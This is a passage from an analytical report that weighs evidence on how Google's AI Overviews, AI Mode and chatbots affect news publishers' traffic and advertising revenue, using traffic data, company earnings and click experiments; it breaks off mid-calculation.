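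A move from websites to apps and video would reduce direct visits in particular. Similarweb's figures for SparkToro cover only browsers and so exclude app use. The British comparison in Search Engine Journal shows a 17.8 per cent fall in direct traffic to YouTube's website, which may well mean people now open YouTube in its app. Sensor Tower, another measurement company, found that time spent on the web fell by 5 per cent in 2025. According to Digital Today, Sensor Tower attributed the decline in markets such as the US partly to greater app use and partly to people spending more time offline after the pandemic.

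The wider web gives a rough idea of the possible size of this general shift. Its fall of 12.2 per cent between the first quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2026 is about 3 per cent a year, or nearly 6 per cent over two years. The ten largest news sites did no worse than that between July 2023 and July 2025, then lost 15 per cent in one year. The wider web had no comparable drop in 2025. *Web rot rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that visits to the top 1,000 sites rose 1.8 per cent in the year to November, but fell 1.6 per cent if sites less than five years old are excluded.

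SparkToro also calculates that visits per internet user fell by 29.2 per cent. Rijo explains that the number of users rose in 2025 largely because official figures for India and China were revised. The actual fall per person is therefore probably smaller, and the figure has little to do with American readers.

Some people have lost interest in the news or in particular publishers, so they no longer type in a site's address or search for its name. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who wrote the Search Engine Journal article and runs search strategy at the Telegraph, argues that this loss of habit is the underlying problem and that AI has only sped it up. Searches for publishers' names fell by roughly 25 to 56 per cent over three years at the titles he could measure. Searches for the Daily Mail have been falling since 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT. He also finds that readers under 35 are leaving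 about a third faster than older ones.

His evidence is mostly British and does not measure news avoidance, but it fits the fall in direct traffic well. It does not fit the losses Define found, because people tired of news would probably stop reading breaking stories before they gave up on recipes and product reviews.

The Daily Mail shows how hard it is to identify the causes of the losses. Its director of search, Carly Steven, says in an article by Tobitt that AI Overviews have had only a small effect on its total traffic, because more than half its users come directly and most of its search visitors look for the Mail by name. Yet Search Engine Land reports that the Mail's US visits fell by 44 per cent in the year to July 2025. If Steven is right, most of that loss had other causes, and the election peak is an obvious possible explanation for part of it.

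Publishers also make decisions that reduce their own traffic. PPC Land notes that the BBC began charging frequent US users $8.99 a month in July 2025. If DCN's figure covers the BBC, it includes any visits lost as a result. The effect does not seem to have lasted, since the BBC's US visits in July 2026 were 3 per cent higher than three years earlier.

### Differences between publishers

Small publishers have lost proportionally more search traffic than large ones. In Chartbeat's network, referrals from search fell by 60 per cent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, by 47 per cent at those with 10,000 to 100,000, and by 22 per cent at larger sites. Chartbeat presents these as one-year changes, whereas Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) describes them as two-year changes. The 22 per cent figure is the relevant one for DCN's "leading" publishers,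 and it applies only to their search traffic.

Traffic trends also vary widely among large news sites. CNN's visits from search fell by 61 per cent between July 2024 and July 2026. Over the three years from July 2023, total US visits rose by 10 per cent at People, 11 per cent at the Wall Street Journal, 14 per cent at the Guardian and 28 per cent at the Associated Press. The Guardian had more than doubled its US staff, and the Associated Press had relaunched its site just before the comparison began. Even so, the Associated Press had 41 per cent fewer visits in July 2026 than at the height of the 2024 campaign.

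US visits to The New York Times did not decline steadily. They were 0.48 per cent higher in July 2026 than in July 2023, which implies about 404 million visits in July 2023. Search Engine Land gives 462 million for July 2025. Visits therefore rose by about 14 per cent from July 2023 to July 2025, the two years closest to DCN's period, unless Similarweb has since revised its estimates.

They then fell by 12 per cent in the year to July 2026. By October the Times was growing again, with 684.7 million visits worldwide. Rijo reports that Press Gazette linked the increase to the company's subscription business, which added 420,000 digital-only subscribers in the third quarter, helped by coverage of the midterm elections. The Times had also gained more visibility in US search results than any other site after Google's March 2026 ranking update. Visibility measures a site's position in the results,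 not how many people click, so it is uncertain how much the update contributed.

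## Evidence on advertising and total revenue

DCN gave the court no published figures to support its claim that advertising and overall revenue had started to decline. However, several large publishers are listed companies that report revenue every quarter. Digital advertising revenue was still growing at most of them in late 2025. In 2026 it fell at three that had lost many visitors from search, while publishers with strong subscription businesses did better.

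### How page views become advertising revenue

Publishers usually price display advertising, the banners and boxes around an article, per thousand ads shown. The industry calls this price the CPM. A site's income from display advertising is:

**display revenue = page views × ads per page × price per thousand ads ÷ 1,000**

The invented site described earlier has 40 million unique visitors and 315 million page views a month. With four ads on each page, it shows 1.26 billion ads, which earn $6.3 million at $5 per thousand. If all ten million occasional visitors leave, page views fall to 300 million and revenue falls to $6.0 million. The site loses a quarter of its visitors but less than 5 per cent of its revenue, and a 5 per cent rise in the ad price, to $5.25, would restore the lost revenue. If a quarter of both the regular and the occasional visitors leave, revenue falls to about $4.7 million,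 and the ad price would have to rise by a third to restore it.

The loss is even smaller if advertisers pay less to reach occasional visitors. *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Mike Reed, chief executive of USA TODAY Co., calls search visitors the lowest-value users by CPM. If ads shown to the occasional visitors sold for $2 per thousand instead of $5, losing all ten million visitors would cost the site $120,000 a month, or about 2 per cent of its display revenue.

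Publishers sell some ads directly to advertisers and the rest through automated auctions, known as programmatic advertising. Directly sold ads fetch higher prices, and strong demand for them can make up for programmatic income lost when page views fall.

Data from two advertising marketplaces give a rough view of ad volume and spending across many sites. According to PPC Land (2026), Index Exchange found that 69 per cent of the publishers on its platform had fewer opportunities to show ads in 2025 than in 2024, with an average decline of 14 per cent. A publisher with that decline would need ad prices to rise by about 16 per cent to earn the same amount. Rijo (2026) reports in *Magnite net income gains 70% to $34m* that income from web and app display ads at Magnite, another marketplace, rose by 5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Advertisers have therefore not abandoned display advertising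 in general, although Magnite's figure includes apps and is weak evidence about news sites in particular.

### USA TODAY Co.

USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, owns a network of American local newspapers, the British publisher Newsquest and USA Today. Its accounts are especially useful because they report both revenue and unique visitors, the measure DCN used.

The company had 180 million unique visitors a month in the first quarter of 2026 and 158 million in the second, a fall of 12 per cent. Most of the loss was in the United States, where Comscore's count fell from about 127 million to 107 million. The British count, from Adobe Analytics, fell from 53 million to 51 million. Kristin Roberts, who runs the company's US media business, attributed the decline to fewer referrals from traditional search. In the third quarter the total was 161 million, 14 per cent lower than a year earlier.

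USA TODAY Co. (2026) reported that its digital advertising revenue grew by 1.8 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2025, to $94.4 million, and described this as the third consecutive quarter of growth. In the second quarter of 2026, digital advertising revenue was $79.8 million, 9.2 per cent less than a year earlier.

Trisha Gosser, the chief financial officer, told investors that the $8.1 million shortfall had three causes of roughly equal size: changes in search, the loss of a programmatic partner, and another company's policy change that affected a partner supplying sponsored links. Search's share would be about $2.7 million, or about 3 per cent of the previous year's digital advertising revenue. The full effect of search was probably somewhat larger, because growth in premium ad sales offset part of the losses.

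Revenue from programmatic ads and sponsored links, which depends heavily on search visitors, fell by 32 per cent in the third quarter. The company announced a programme to cut annual costs by $100 million. In April it had expected full-year revenue to be flat or down by a low single-digit percentage, excluding acquisitions, closures and currency changes, but by November it expected a mid-single-digit fall, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026).

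Total revenue has been falling for much longer. It fell by 8.3 per cent in 2025, from $2.51 billion to $2.30 billion, and print and commercial revenue accounted for about three-quarters of the loss. On a same-store basis, which makes the adjustments described above, revenue fell by 3.9 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, the company's best result since early 2022. Its revenue was therefore already shrinking before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before DCN's period.

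### People Inc. and Ziff Davis

People Inc., formerly Dotdash Meredith, publishes People, Allrecipes, Investopedia and other magazines and advice sites. Google supplied about 60 per cent of its traffic in 2021 and 24 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. Its income from programmatic advertising declined, and its total digital advertising revenue fell 3 per cent that quarter, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*.

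People Inc.'s advertising revenue then recovered, growing by 9 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 even though visits to its main sites fell by 13 per cent. On an earnings call, its parent company, IAC (2026), credited sales on other platforms. People Inc. also reaches audiences through Apple News, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, so it can earn advertising money from people who never open its websites.

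In the third quarter of 2026, visits to People Inc.'s 19 main sites fell 26 per cent from a year earlier, and its digital advertising revenue fell 8 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). The company attributed the lost visits mainly to AI-based search and discovery.

Ziff Davis, one of the news publishers suing OpenAI, had a similar delay between falling traffic and falling revenue. Its referrals from Google fell by about 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, but its revenue from advertising and performance marketing (mainly commissions on sales to readers) rose by 5.9 per cent. Vivek Shah, the chief executive, told investors at the time that the story about AI Overviews "really hasn't been relevant to our businesses". A year later, Google referrals had fallen by a further 37 per cent and that revenue had fallen by 7.7 per cent.

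The table compares traffic and advertising at the three companies. Each figure is a change from the same quarter a year earlier.

| Company and quarter | Traffic measure | Traffic | Digital advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Inc., Q1 2025 | Visits to main sites | −3% | +1% |
| People Inc., Q4 2025 | Visits to main sites | −13% | +9% |
| People Inc., Q3 2026 | Visits to main sites | −26% | −8% |
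| Ziff Davis, Q3 2025 | Google referrals | −23% | +5.9% |
| Ziff Davis, Q3 2026 | Google referrals | −37% | −7.7% |
| USA TODAY Co., Q2 2026 | Unique visitors | about −13% | −9.2% |

The Ziff Davis figures include performance marketing. Advertising did better than traffic in every row. The gap was smallest at USA TODAY Co., where two of the three causes Gosser named were unrelated to visitor numbers.

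Shah told investors in late 2025 that 35 per cent of Ziff Davis's revenue depended on traffic and that search supplied half of that traffic, so search supported about 17.5 per cent of revenue. Losing 37 per cent of search visits would then reduce revenue by about 6.5 per cent, close to the 5.6 per cent fall in total revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The same calculation implies a loss of about 4 per cent from the previous year's drop in referrals, but advertising revenue grew that year. Acquisitions may explain part of the difference, since the company spent $218 million on them in 2024, according to its cash-flow statement.

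The 5.6 per cent figure implies revenue of about $306 million in the third quarter of 2025, but Ziff Davis originally reported an average of $348 million a quarter for the first nine months of that year. The later comparison behind the 5.6 per cent figure probably excludes a business that the company has since sold or plans to sell.

Ziff Davis's revenue rose by 3.5 per cent to $1.45 billion in 2025, although it fell by 1.5 per cent in the last quarter, the first fall of the year. Revenue at its technology and shopping division, which includes CNET, fell by 18 per cent, while health and wellness revenue grew by 8.6 per cent. A company's total revenue can therefore obscure a steep loss at the sites most exposed to search.

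### The New York Times and other publishers

DCN's revenue claim fits The New York Times least well. The Times's digital advertising revenue rose 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, to $98 million. Will Bardeen, its chief financial officer, credited strong demand from advertisers and "new advertising supply", meaning more places to show ads. In the formula, both the price and the number of ads can rise without more readers. The Times was still adding subscribers quickly a year later, and Editor and Publisher's *The New York Times adds 420,000 digital subscribers* describes it as roughly on track for 15 million by the end of 2027.

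News Corp's total revenue rose by 6 per cent in the quarter to September 2026, to $2.28 billion. Profit at its News Media division fell by 40 per cent, so the group's growth came from its other divisions. Digital advertising at its subsidiary Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, had grown by 2 per cent a year earlier.

BuzzFeed, which relies much more on free content, was already in decline in 2025. Its advertising revenue fell by 11 per cent in the third quarter, to $22.2 million. The company blamed the economy, weaker demand from advertisers and its own shift towards programmatic sales.

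Revenue growth may be slowing even at the stronger companies. According to Programmatic Spain's *Los grandes publishers crecen en ingresos*, the Times, News Corp and others expect slower growth because of falling traffic and greater demands from advertisers.

### Subscriptions, licensing, events and print

Advertising is only one part of a publisher's revenue, and the other parts can move in the opposite direction. In the third quarter of 2026, People Inc.'s advertising revenue fell by roughly $13 million, but its licensing revenue rose by about $17 million, to $52.7 million, and its digital revenue as a whole grew by 2 per cent. Print revenue fell by $25 million, which left the company's total revenue down 5 per cent. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly attribute the decline to the company's websites rather than its magazines.

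Over the whole of 2025, digital revenue grew by 10 per cent, print revenue fell by 14 per cent and total revenue fell by 1 per cent, according to *IAC FY 2025 Search revenue falls 45% to USD 212.88 million*. Visits fell by 10 per cent that year.

People Inc.'s accounts combine licensing payments from OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta with those from older kinds of deal, such as the one with Apple News. The 49 per cent rise in its licensing revenue therefore does not measure AI income alone.

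AI licensing can also make revenue uneven from one quarter to the next. USA TODAY Co. reports AI deals together with other licensing and syndication revenue. That combined revenue was about $33.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, after agreements with Meta and Microsoft, and $20.4 million in the second. The $13.4 million drop was larger than the company's year-on-year decline in digital advertising revenue in the second quarter. Digital advertising brought in $80.9 million in the first quarter, more than twice the combined licensing and syndication revenue, although PPC Land (2026) said in a headline that the company had made more from AI than from ads that quarter.

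Even a big AI deal may add little to a large group's revenue. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth $250 million over five years. Spread evenly, that is $12.5 million a quarter, or about 0.5 per cent of the group's revenue. Ziff Davis has said it is open to such deals but is waiting for clarity from its lawsuit against OpenAI, so the litigation affects when some of this income arrives. Whether the law recognises licensing as a market that AI companies can harm is a separate question.

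Subscription revenue can grow while the number of subscribers falls. USA TODAY Co. had 16 per cent fewer digital-only subscriptions in June 2026 than a year earlier, but earned 6.8 per cent more from them. Average revenue per subscriber rose 34 per cent, partly because the company relied less on deep discounts. Roberts warned investors not to expect increases of that size to continue.

Events bring in money from ticket buyers and sponsors regardless of search traffic. Revenue that does not depend on website visits, including events and AI licensing, now makes up 43 per cent of People Inc.'s digital revenue, according to *People Inc.、検索流入70%減でも増収 非セッション型収益が全体の43%に* (久遠, 2026), an article on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation.

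### The British revenue index

The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, and the accounting firm Deloitte track digital revenue at a small group of publishers. Their index excludes print, which avoids one of the main difficulties with company totals. Revenue grew in all four quarters of 2025, then fell 4.55 per cent year on year in the first quarter of 2026, from £160.2 million to £152.9 million, according to AOP's *Digital Publisher Revenues Saw 4.55% YoY Decline in Q1 2026* (2026).

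The timing is similar to that in the American accounts, but the details differ. Display advertising rose by 5.06 per cent and subscriptions by 0.63 per cent. The largest loss, almost £5 million, was in a miscellaneous category and made up about two-thirds of the total fall. Recruitment advertising fell by 45 per cent and other classified advertising by 38 per cent.

AOP suggests that AI answers contributed to these losses, but the evidence is thin. Tobitt (2026) explains in *‘First tremors’ of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit* that the miscellaneous category includes sales of reader data, content recommendation boxes and AI licensing. A large licence payment in early 2025 that did not recur a year later would look the same in the figures as a loss of readers. AOP also points to advertising agencies that withdrew from a scheme for buying ads directly from publishers. Recruitment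 advertising also depends on how many employers are hiring. Richard Reeves, AOP's managing director, calls the results "the first tremors in an earthquake" but says AI is not the only cause.

The index covers only 13 publishers, nine serving consumers and four serving businesses. Eight of them (62 per cent) reported growth. Combined revenue therefore fell because losses at a minority of publishers exceeded the gains at these eight, and one or two large publishers could account for much of the decline.

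### A delayed decline at some publishers

The companies' accounts do not show a general decline in advertising revenue by the end of 2025, so they give DCN's revenue claim little support if it covers the same years as DCN's visitor count. They support the claim better if it extends to the autumn of 2026, when DCN filed its brief, because advertising revenue had fallen by then at People Inc., Ziff Davis and USA TODAY Co. All three had lost search traffic well before they lost much advertising revenue.

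The formula would predict this delay if the least valuable visitors leave first and publishers raise prices or find other places to sell ads. Those measures may not offset a larger loss of traffic. The Times and the eight growing British publishers are exceptions to the decline. However, none of these figures is adjusted for inflation, so a publisher whose revenue grew by 1 or 2 per cent may still have earned less in real terms.

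The listed companies are also an incomplete sample. DCN's figure may include private publishers and divisions of larger groups that do not report separate results, and some of these may be doing worse. For example, Editor and Publisher's *Business Insider cuts 25% of staff* reports that Business Insider is cutting about a quarter of its staff as its audience declines.

The accounts record how much money came in, but they are much weaker evidence of cause, because the explanations come from executives with their own interests. Shah played down AI Overviews when advertising was growing and emphasised lost Google traffic when advertising was falling. USA TODAY Co. is also suing Google for $901 million in a separate advertising technology case, so it has reasons to stress Google's part in its losses.

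Other changes affected revenue in the same period. In early 2025, uncertainty over US tariffs stopped programmatic prices from rising at People Inc., and the Chinese retailers Temu and Shein cut their American advertising, according to AdExchanger's *Dotdash Meredith’s Earnings Are Flat, Following Google Grief And Tariff Trouble*. Neil Vogel, the company's chief executive, said then that publishers could not tell how much traffic they had lost to AI Overviews, because Google had made other changes to search, such as showing Reddit more prominently.

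Most of the companies' explanations concern Google, and the companies don't estimate how much advertising revenue they lost to ChatGPT or Copilot. Total revenue is an even less direct measure of those losses because OpenAI and Microsoft pay some of the same publishers for their articles. These licence fees can keep a publisher's total revenue steady even if ChatGPT or Copilot is drawing readers away.

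## Experiments and browsing studies on AI summaries

Visitor counts and company accounts cannot separate the effect of AI answers from everything else that changed after 2023. Researchers have made more progress by comparing how people use Google with and without an AI summary on the page. Two randomized experiments published in 2026 found that the summaries substantially reduce clicks to websites, although the loss is much smaller as a share of all visits to a publisher. This evidence concerns Google, so it applies to ChatGPT and Copilot only by analogy.

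### How AI Overviews and AI Mode work

When someone searches Google, its systems estimate whether an AI Overview would add anything to the usual results and whether they can produce a reliable one. If so, Google finds web pages on the question, and a language model uses them to write a short answer, which appears with links to some of the pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) therefore likens the feature to retrieval systems rather than to a chatbot answering from its training alone. The summary usually appears above the ordinary results and sometimes above the advertisements.

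The median Google AI summary in March 2025 was 67 words long, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Nearly nine in ten summaries cited at least three sources. About 5 per cent linked to news sites, the same share as standard results. Google produced summaries for 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, 53 per cent of those with ten words or more, and 60 per cent of those beginning with a question word such as "who" or "why".

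A reader who typed just a newspaper's name was therefore unlikely to see a summary in early 2025, but that may have changed. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, checked Google's US results for 100 global brand names every week from July to September 2026. Summaries appeared for five of 98 names at the start of July and later for 63 of 100, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*.

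AI Mode is a separate search page where users can put questions and follow-ups to Google's Gemini model. Its generated answer replaces the usual list of links, while an AI Overview appears above that list.

Google made AI Overviews part of ordinary search for US users in mid-May 2024. It rolled out AI Mode in the US in May 2025, two months after launching a beta version, as Digiday reported at the time. The two features can hardly explain any visitors that publishers lost between January 2023 and mid-May 2024, which is nearly half of the longest period DCN could have measured. If DCN compared whole years, its 2025 figures would cover a year in which AI Overviews were available throughout and AI Mode for about seven months.

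### Experiments that hid the summaries

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran a field experiment with 1,065 American adults in January and February 2026. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, describe the procedure:

1. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. They accepted only those who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their browser, on a desktop computer.
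2. Participants installed a browser extension. It checked their previous 20 days of browsing and excluded light users, such as anyone with fewer than ten visits to Google.
3. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group saw Google as usual. For another group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining people to AI Mode for every search.
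4. The extension recorded searches, clicks and scrolling for up to two weeks. Participants who kept it installed earned a bonus, and then answered a survey.

The extension detected each summary before removing it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups. Google produced summaries for about 41 per cent of searches. On those searches, people clicked through to outside websites 0.62 times per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.37 times when they could see it, a fall of 40 per cent. The share of searches with no click to any website rose from 54 to 73 per cent.

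*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports these revised results, which are almost the same as those in the April draft. According to PPC Land, the comparison covers groups of 396 and 374 people and 68,089 searches. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that did not trigger a summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Radsch also reports that the effect reversed when the researchers switched the groups.

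Most of the lost clicks would have gone to the first three ordinary results, and the loss was concentrated in searches where the summary was at the top of the page. Links inside the summaries supplied about 7 per cent of the remaining outbound clicks. That was roughly three clicks per 100 searches, compared with 25 lost per 100. Clicks on advertisements did not change.

Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa found a similar effect in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, released on 18 August 2026. In their preregistered experiment, 1,100 participants used Google in their everyday browsing. The researchers removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode for one group and gave another group only AI Mode. In *Examining New Research*, a summary of the paper, the search marketer Lazuk (2026) reports that removing the AI features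 raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points.

The two experiments agree more closely than they appear to from their headline numbers. In Agarwal and Sen's data, AI summaries lowered the share of searches with a click by 19 percentage points among the 41 per cent of searches that triggered a summary, which is about 7.8 points across all searches.

A drop of 8.8 percentage points means a loss of more than 8.8 per cent. If, for example, 48.8 per cent of searches lead to a click with the AI features off and 40 per cent do with them on, the features cut the number of searches that send someone to a website by 18 per cent.

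Google's main reply to publishers is that AI features complement websites. People who find search more useful might search more often, and so click as much overall as before. But Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches. Google also argues that the clicks it now sends are higher quality. The Indian School of Business's *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that visitors spent about as long on websites, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had seen a summary. This is evidence against Google's claim, although time on a page does not show whether a visitor later bought a subscription.

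Two weeks is too short to see whether people gradually stop visiting sites they no longer come across. Agarwal and Sen's participants were also active desktop users, while much searching happens on phones, where Radsch expects the losses to be worse. However, The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a usability study in which outbound clicks fell by about two-thirds on desktop and by nearly half on phones.

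### Searching only in AI Mode

Among the participants whom Wang and her colleagues restricted to AI Mode, the share of searches that led to an outside website fell by 18.8 points, and clicks to news sites, Reddit and Wikipedia also fell. The restriction lasted one week, according to *Studie*, an article by Dobler (2026) in the German web magazine Dr. Web. These participants had fewer search sessions but spent more time on each, and they trusted the results less and were less satisfied with them.

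Use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points in this group. Those engines can also send visits to publishers, so the fall in clicks from Google probably overstates the visits publishers lost.

Agarwal and Sen found that their AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, about 32 per cent fewer than the control group's 0.53. They treat this result as exploratory because many people dropped out or installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed may have liked AI answers more than average, and so clicked less than the others would have.

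Participants in both experiments had to use AI Mode for all their searches. In 2025, Google's users could choose when to use it, and someone who used it for a quick factual question might not have clicked on a link anyway. The experiments therefore don't show how many visits publishers lost to AI Mode during the period DCN covered.

AI search can have a different effect when a publisher runs it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) examined an AI search tool inside one publisher's archive. Readers opened fewer articles per search but searched more, so each reader opened slightly more articles overall. The paper cautions that a service such as Google may keep those follow-up searches on its own site, without increasing publishers' readership.

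### The loss of search visits to Wikipedia

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Mehrzad Khosravi and Hema Yoganarasimhan of the University of Washington used the uneven launch of AI Overviews as a natural experiment. They compared search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions of the same articles. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where AI Overviews became standard in May 2024. The German and French editions draw most of their readers from European countries where Google began its standard launch only in early 2025.

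The data are monthly and run from December 2023 to December 2024. The German comparison covers 499,927 pairs of articles. The table shows the average monthly search visits per article.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to the English articles fell to 84.3 per cent of their earlier level, and visits to the German ones to 89.2 per cent. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 94.5 per cent, so English visits fell by about 5.5 per cent relative to German visits. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that visits to both editions would have changed by the same percentage without AI Overviews.

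The study makes the comparison with a regression that allows for each article's usual popularity in each language and for monthly changes common to both languages. Its estimate for English articles after the launch is −0.0561 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a percentage as follows:

**exp(−0.0561) − 1 = −5.45 per cent**

The French comparison gives −4.82 per cent. From the average of the two, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

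A simple before-and-after comparison of English Wikipedia would have made the loss look nearly three times as large. DCN's figure is this kind of comparison.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran several checks on their assumption. When they moved the launch date to March 2024 as a test, they found no significant effect. They also found that the estimate stays clearly negative if the editions drifted apart for other reasons by up to 40 per cent of the largest pre-launch change in the German comparison, or up to 35 per cent in the French one. That margin is fairly narrow, because drift as large as the biggest pre-launch change could leave the result statistically uncertain.

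In Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's third test, search visits to English articles fell by 16.53 per cent relative to Japanese articles. They give this result less weight because Japanese readers differ more from English readers and the data end before August 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews in Japan.

Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Referrals count only the page on which a visitor arrives from a search engine, not the pages they then reach through links to other articles. Those links account for roughly 40 per cent of Wikipedia's traffic. Someone who never arrives can't follow them, so the total loss of page views could be larger than the loss of referrals.

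The 5 per cent estimate also includes many readers who could not have seen a summary. If the whole effect came from the 40 per cent of traffic that is American, American search visits fell by about 13 per cent. The actual fall was probably smaller, because Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during 2024.

### What Pew found in ordinary browsing

Pew Research Center's study falls within DCN's period, unlike the two randomized experiments. It used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app, and covered 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. About 18 per cent of those searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link in the summary itself in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They stopped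 browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

Pew did not see the results pages people saw, so it repeated their searches between 7 and 17 April and recorded whether Google produced a summary. If Google had added or dropped a summary since the original search, Pew put the search in the wrong group. Such errors, if random, usually make two groups look more alike, so they are more likely to have hidden part of the difference than to have created it.

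A more serious weakness is that Pew compared different searches. Long questions often trigger summaries, and even without one, a person may find the answer in the short extracts Google shows under each link. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) addressed this problem with a regression on the same panel's browsing data, and still found fewer clicks when a summary appeared, after accounting for the person and the type of query. The regression can't account for every difference between two searches, but the later randomized experiment found an effect in the same direction.

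Google called Pew's method unrepresentative and said it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day, according to Particle.news' *Google AI Overviews Halve Clicks as Google and Pew Disagree on Impact*. That total is compatible with Pew's finding, because it does not show how many clicks websites would have received without summaries. Google also said it had not seen a "dramatic decline" in outbound clicks, but it would not share its data, 9to5Google reported.

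### Estimates from publishers and software companies

DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and Metro, gave Britain's Competition and Markets Authority a much higher figure. It said click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent in 2025 and blamed AI Overviews, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A click-through rate is the share of a site's appearances in search results that lead to a click.

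The fall in click-through rate of "as much as" 89 per cent that DMG Media reported is the worst case rather than the average. The company was addressing a regulator with power over Google, so it had a reason to choose its most striking number. A lower click-through rate also need not mean fewer visits. If a site appears in search results 1,000 times and gets 100 clicks, its rate is 10 per cent. If it then appears 2,000 times and still gets 100 clicks, the rate halves but the number of visits stays the same.

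Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has described the total volume of clicks to websites as "relatively stable". Her claim and DMG Media's could both be true, because hers covers the whole web and DMG Media's covers the worst-affected searches at one publisher. Google has not published separate figures for news sites.

Ahrefs' *New Research* estimates that a summary reduces clicks by 58 per cent for the top-ranked page, about half for the second, and nearly 20 per cent for the tenth. The pattern is similar to Agarwal and Sen's, but Ahrefs did not randomly choose which searches had summaries.

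Semrush, another search-software company, found the opposite trend. Among search terms that trigger AI Overviews, the share of searches with no click fell from more than 45 per cent in January 2025 to 38 per cent in October, AdExchanger reports. Users may have started to click more as they got used to the summaries. Or Google may have added summaries to searches that were always likely to lead to a click, which would lower the no-click share even if nobody changed their behaviour.

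*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a test in which one site kept its pages out of Google's AI features. The site estimated that those features had been supplying 21 per cent of its clicks, and saw a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings. When one site opts out, Google can still show a summary written from other sites' pages, so the site loses the clicks from its links in the summary, while readers can still get their answer there without visiting the site. The estimate therefore does not mean that AI Overviews had increased the site's traffic by 21 per cent.

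### Why the estimates differ

The main figures describe different things, as the table shows.

| Source | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | Same kinds of search with the summary hidden | Clicks per search, where Google produced a summary | −40% |
| Wang and colleagues | Google without AI features | Share of all searches with an outside click | 8.8 points higher without AI |
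| Pew Research Center | Searches without a summary | Share of visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% against 15% |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | German versions of the same articles | Monthly search visits to English Wikipedia | −5.45% |
| Ahrefs | Estimate without a summary | Clicks to the top-ranked page | −58% |
| DMG Media | Not specified in reporting | Click-through rate, worst case | −89% |

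Much of the gap between 40 per cent and 5 per cent comes from counting different searches. In Agarwal and Sen's study, summaries reduced clicks by about 25 per 100 searches that triggered one, or about ten per 100 searches of every kind. The control group made 53 clicks per 100 searches, so it would have made about 63 without summaries. Summaries therefore reduced its clicks by about 16 per cent overall. If a site lost that share of clicks among its American readers and none elsewhere, and 40 per cent of its readers were American, it would lose about 6.5 per cent of its search visits. This is close to the Wikipedia estimate, although the match may be partly luck because the two studies took place more than a year apart.

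An experiment's results also depend on the page used for comparison. For years before AI Overviews, Google answered some questions with featured snippets, extracts from a single web page shown above the other results. These could also remove the need to click. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out that AI Overviews replaced snippets on some searches and joined them on others. An experiment that removes the summary without replacing it may therefore exaggerate the change since 2023. The Wikipedia study avoids this problem because its earlier months show Google as it was before the launch.

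The effect of AI Overviews also varies by website. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more commenting on Reddit after AI Overviews arrived, and suggest that frequent links from the summaries may have contributed. Wikipedia is also among the most frequently cited sites, but it lost visits. A news publisher may do better or worse than Wikipedia, depending on whether a short summary answers the questions that used to bring people to its site.

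### From lost clicks to lost visits

A loss of clicks on some Google searches becomes a much smaller loss of total visits, because publishers also have readers who arrive by other routes. The calculation is:

**share of visits lost = search's share of visits × share of those searches with a summary × fall in clicks on those searches**

Take an invented publisher and assume that:

- search brings 40 per cent of its visits;
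- summaries appear on 30 per cent of the searches that would have brought those visits;
- each summary halves the chance of a visit.

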